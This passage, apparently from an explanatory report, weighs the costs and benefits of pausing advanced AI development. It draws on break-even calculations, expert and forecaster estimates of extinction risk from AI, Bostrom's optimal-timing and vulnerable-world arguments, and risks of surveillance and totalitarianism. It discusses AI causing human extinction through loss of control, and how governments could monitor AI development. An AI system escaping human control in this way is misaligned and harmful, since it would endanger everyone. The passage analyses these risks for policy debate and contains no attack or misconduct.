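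Bostrom thinks a short pause helps most just before launch, because he expects researchers to learn much faster once they have the finished system to study. In one scenario, they cut the remaining risk by 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent a year for the next 12 months, and 5 percent a year for the following five years. If the risk starts at 5 percent, the best pause is 3.6 months. If it starts at 20 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years, which roughly halves the risk. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to move quickly towards the capability and then slow down before using it.

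Some people would benefit from a longer delay than others. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 0.1 percent chance of dying in the next year, so a year's delay is worth it for them if it cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. A patient with a 10 percent chance of dying this year would need a cut of about 10 points. Jones and Bostrom both point out that poor people also have more to gain from AI and less to lose. A government that gives extra weight to the worst-off would therefore wait less.

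The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic complains that its calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems and will still be quoted in favour of speed. Bostrom replies that he considers counting only existing people to be part of a more complicated view, not a complete one.

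### A break-even example

About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7 percent of humanity. If advanced AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, unless it killed everyone, then a year's delay would mean 60 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Extinction would kill all 8.3 billion people, so the delay would save more people than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

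The exact break-even cut is a little lower when AI is dangerous. If AI has a 40 percent chance of killing everyone, the people who die during the delay would have had a 40 percent chance of dying anyway, so the break-even cut is only 0.42 percentage points.

Bostrom's late pause easily passes this test. During a wait of 1.3 years, 0.9 percent of humanity would die, but the risk would fall from 20 to about 10 percent. After that, progress would reduce the remaining risk by only 5 percent a year, so another year would lower it by half a point, which is not quite enough to justify the deaths.

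### Where the risk estimates come from

Nobody has seen a civilization build superintelligence, so every estimate of the danger is a judgement. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median researcher put the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power at 5 percent. A separate group, asked only about such disasters caused by people failing to control AI, gave a median of 10 percent. A disaster caused by loss of control cannot be more likely than one caused by AI in any way, so the answers evidently depend on the wording.

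The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which AI experts debated with superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

Individual opinions differ even more. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. In 2008, when AI was far less capable, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib that he doubted it was a greater threat to anyone's life than air travel.

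These differences largely decide whether a one-year delay can pay:

| Estimate | Chance of catastrophe | Share of the risk that the delay must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | More than all of it |
| AI experts in the tournament | 3% | 23% |
| Median researcher in the survey | 5 to 10% | 13 to 6% |
| Roussel and colleagues' assumption | 15% | 4% |
| Gan's assumption for a race | 40% | 1% |
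| AI Futures Project's figures for a race | 80% | 0.2% |

The definitions vary, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Someone who agrees with the superforecasters should reject the delay even if it would make AI perfectly safe. Someone who agrees with the median researcher should accept it if a year of work would remove about a tenth of the danger. Someone who agrees with the last row should accept it even if that work would remove very little of the danger.

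### Smaller benefits, future people and failed pauses

The assumption that AI would end all deaths on arrival is generous. New medicines need trials, factories and doctors, and many people die in accidents or wars. Other assumptions in the example make a pause look better or worse than it is. Changing them one at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Cut in extinction risk needed for a year's delay |
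|---|---|
| None | 0.7 points |
| AI prevents only half of deaths | 0.35 points |
| AI gives everyone just ten more years | 0.14 points |
| Ten future people count for each living one | 0.06 points |
| There is a 50% chance that the pause has no effect on the risk | 1.4 points if it works |
| There is a 25% chance that the pause raises the risk by 1 point | 1.3 points if it works |
| There is a 1% chance that the pause never ends | 1.7 points |

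Counting future people favours patience because extinction would prevent all of them from living, while a year's delay would make little difference to them. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work similarly concluded that, if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

Waiting also harms future people if AI would protect them from other disasters. Suppose nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers carry a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction, and safe AI would remove it. The required cut then rises from 0.06 to 0.16 points. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs AI's dangers against such background risks and finds that humanity could rationally accept an AI risk of a few percent. Binder adds that selfish people should accept even more risk, so better safety techniques might tempt them to launch sooner.

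Jones finds that if AI brings unlimited income and halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent when γ is 2. This is a strong argument against a permanent ban, but it has little bearing on a short pause, even though it seems to contradict the case for patience. In the model, society adopts AI now or never, and never adopting it would deny longer lives to every future generation, which a year's delay would not do.

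In this example, a permanent pause would be nearly as bad as extinction for people now alive, because they would all eventually die. So even a 1 percent chance of a permanent pause more than doubles the required cut. Bostrom thinks an international ban is especially likely to become permanent, since no country would be left where development could continue. A fixed end date would help, although a government could extend it.

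Bostrom also describes how a pause might increase the danger. Work could move to less careful countries or into secret military projects, where fewer outsiders would see it. If chips and algorithms kept improving, progress after the pause could be explosive. Each possibility depends heavily on how the pause is designed, so a figure for pauses in general is of little use.

### Surveillance and the vulnerable world

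Plan A's estimates suggest that expense is a minor drawback of monitoring. The larger worries are what governments might do with the power to monitor and how extensive that power would have to be.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues for monitoring on a huge scale. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear bombs happen to require rare materials and a large industry. Bostrom argues that if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery, civilization might not have survived the discovery.

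Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. Devastation means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Today's world is exposed because states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing something very destructive or solve problems that require all states to cooperate, and because people have many different motives, with a few willing to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

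Very effective policing would deal with the individuals, and strong global governance would deal with the states. To illustrate such policing, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the recordings and alerts an officer if someone seems to be preparing an attack. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output.

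For today's population that is about $1.2 trillion a year. If that money could instead save one life for every $1 million spent, it would save 1.2 million people, or 0.014 percent of humanity. Even this extreme system would raise the break-even cut only from 0.7 to about 0.71 points, as long as nobody abused it.

Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false. He told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He argues that the world would need mass surveillance to protect itself against every kind of black ball, but leaves open whether the protection would be worth the dangers.

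Governments can limit frontier AI by watching chip factories and large data centres, which leaves nearly everyone's private life alone and does not yet require anything like the tags. But if better algorithms eventually let a small group train a dangerous model on ordinary computers, inspectors would have to watch many more people to enforce the same limit. A pause that lasts for decades could therefore gradually come to require surveillance closer to the Panopticon.

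### The danger of permanent oppression

Caplan wrote a chapter on totalitarianism for a book on global catastrophes. In the Econlib post, he gives a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He worries that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the reason for creating a world government, which might then turn totalitarian. He thinks "moderation and inaction are underrated" because governments have often done more harm by fighting a problem than the problem itself would have.

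An earlier post on Econlib (2005) explains why world government would be especially dangerous. To last, a totalitarian state must pass from each ruler to a successor who still believes in it. While freer countries exist, it must either expose its future leaders to outside influences, which may weaken their commitment, or fall behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it would not face this choice. Technology that solved the problem of succession would remove the other main weakness, and the obedient armies and police discussed earlier could also help such a government suppress revolts.

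In the break-even example, this danger adds directly to the cost of the pause. The table shows the cut in extinction risk that a one-year delay would need if monitoring increased the chance of permanent totalitarian rule:

| Added chance of permanent totalitarian rule | If it is half as bad as extinction | If it is as bad as extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.75 points | 0.8 points |
| 1 point | 1.2 points | 1.7 points |
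| 5 points | 3.2 points | 5.7 points |

Caplan's estimate of a 5 percent chance of totalitarian rule over a thousand years works out to about 0.05 percent per decade if the risk is spread evenly. A monitoring system that lasted ten years would have to make totalitarian rule about 20 times as likely to add a full percentage point. That increase seems too large to expect from inspections of data centres, but less obviously so from cameras around everyone's neck.

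Counting future people makes oppression a larger part of the total loss from restraint. With ten future people for each living one, the loss from delay shrinks from 0.7 to 0.06 points, but permanent oppression would harm future people too, so the loss from it does not shrink. Anyone who supports a pause for the sake of future generations therefore has more reason to worry about who controls the monitoring than about a year of lost medicine.

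Racing could also end in permanent oppression if the winner used a decisive advantage to rule everyone else, so the risk of oppression under a race must be compared with the risk under a pause. If a race carried a 3 percent chance of permanent oppression and a monitored pause carried a 1 percent chance, the pause would reduce the danger Caplan describes. That reduction could justify the pause even if pausing had no effect on the risk of extinction.

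His argument also applies much less to a treaty between rivals than to a world government. If the United States and China inspect each other's data centres, both remain independent and either can leave the agreement. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* warns that totalitarians might capture institutions built to control dangerous technology, but does not consider this particularly likely. An agreement that expires, covers only large concentrations of chips and gives no country sole control of the data would reduce the danger further, but those limits would also make it easier to leave or evade.

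### Pausing early, late or alone

Carl Shulman opposed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training large models. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he argues that a pause is worth much more once AI can automate AI research, because progress will then be very fast. At that point, six months instead of two to make a system safe could matter enormously. Clear evidence of what AI can do would also increase political support for stopping.

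At Bostrom's illustrative rates, a 3.6-month pause after the system exists would cut a 20 percent risk by about 6 percentage points. The same pause years earlier, when safety research reduces the risk by 5 percent a year, would cut it by only 0.3 points. If the public will tolerate only one pause, waiting is better as long as the later pause has more than a 5 percent chance of being carried out.

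Shulman's other objection is that voluntary pauses hand influence to the least careful. Suppose a careful company has a 60 percent chance of building superintelligence first, with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if it does, and a careless rival has a 40 percent chance, with a 30 percent risk. The overall risk is 18 percent. If the careful company pauses alone, it might cut its own risk to 8 percent but lower its chance of being first to 50 percent, which would raise the overall risk to 19 percent. If the rival stopped for just as long and did nothing useful with the time, the overall risk would drop to about 17 percent. Gan similarly found that some rules for slowing only one country increase the danger for everyone.

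An early pause also uses up political support, because a moratorium would infuriate people who doubt the danger. Shulman thinks the same effort would achieve more in alignment research or government supervision of the companies. He is more favourable to a binding agreement among all the great powers, which would not shift influence to whoever refused to stop. Without one, he would prefer a race between large international blocs with a clear leader, because the leader could spend extra months on safety without losing its lead. He considers a close race between companies the worst case.

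The main reply is that governments may notice the danger too late. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom points out that international agreements can take decades even when everyone accepts the threat, as with nuclear weapons. Protection could be needed much sooner than that after a danger becomes obvious. It could even be needed before then, if people keep denying the danger or if explaining it would spread dangerous knowledge. Shulman's own forecast strengthens this reply, because if progress speeds up as much as he expects, negotiators will have the least time when a pause is worth the most.

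Preparing for a pause early but starting it late would answer much of both objections. Governments could register chips, test inspection equipment and agree on warning signs while companies continued to train new models. Shulman supports one such measure, requiring developers to tell the government about training powerful new models, because it keeps the option of a later pause without slowing anyone down much. Bostrom likewise considers building surveillance in advance and leaving most of it unused. He admits that even an unused system makes oppression more likely, since whoever later takes power could switch it on.
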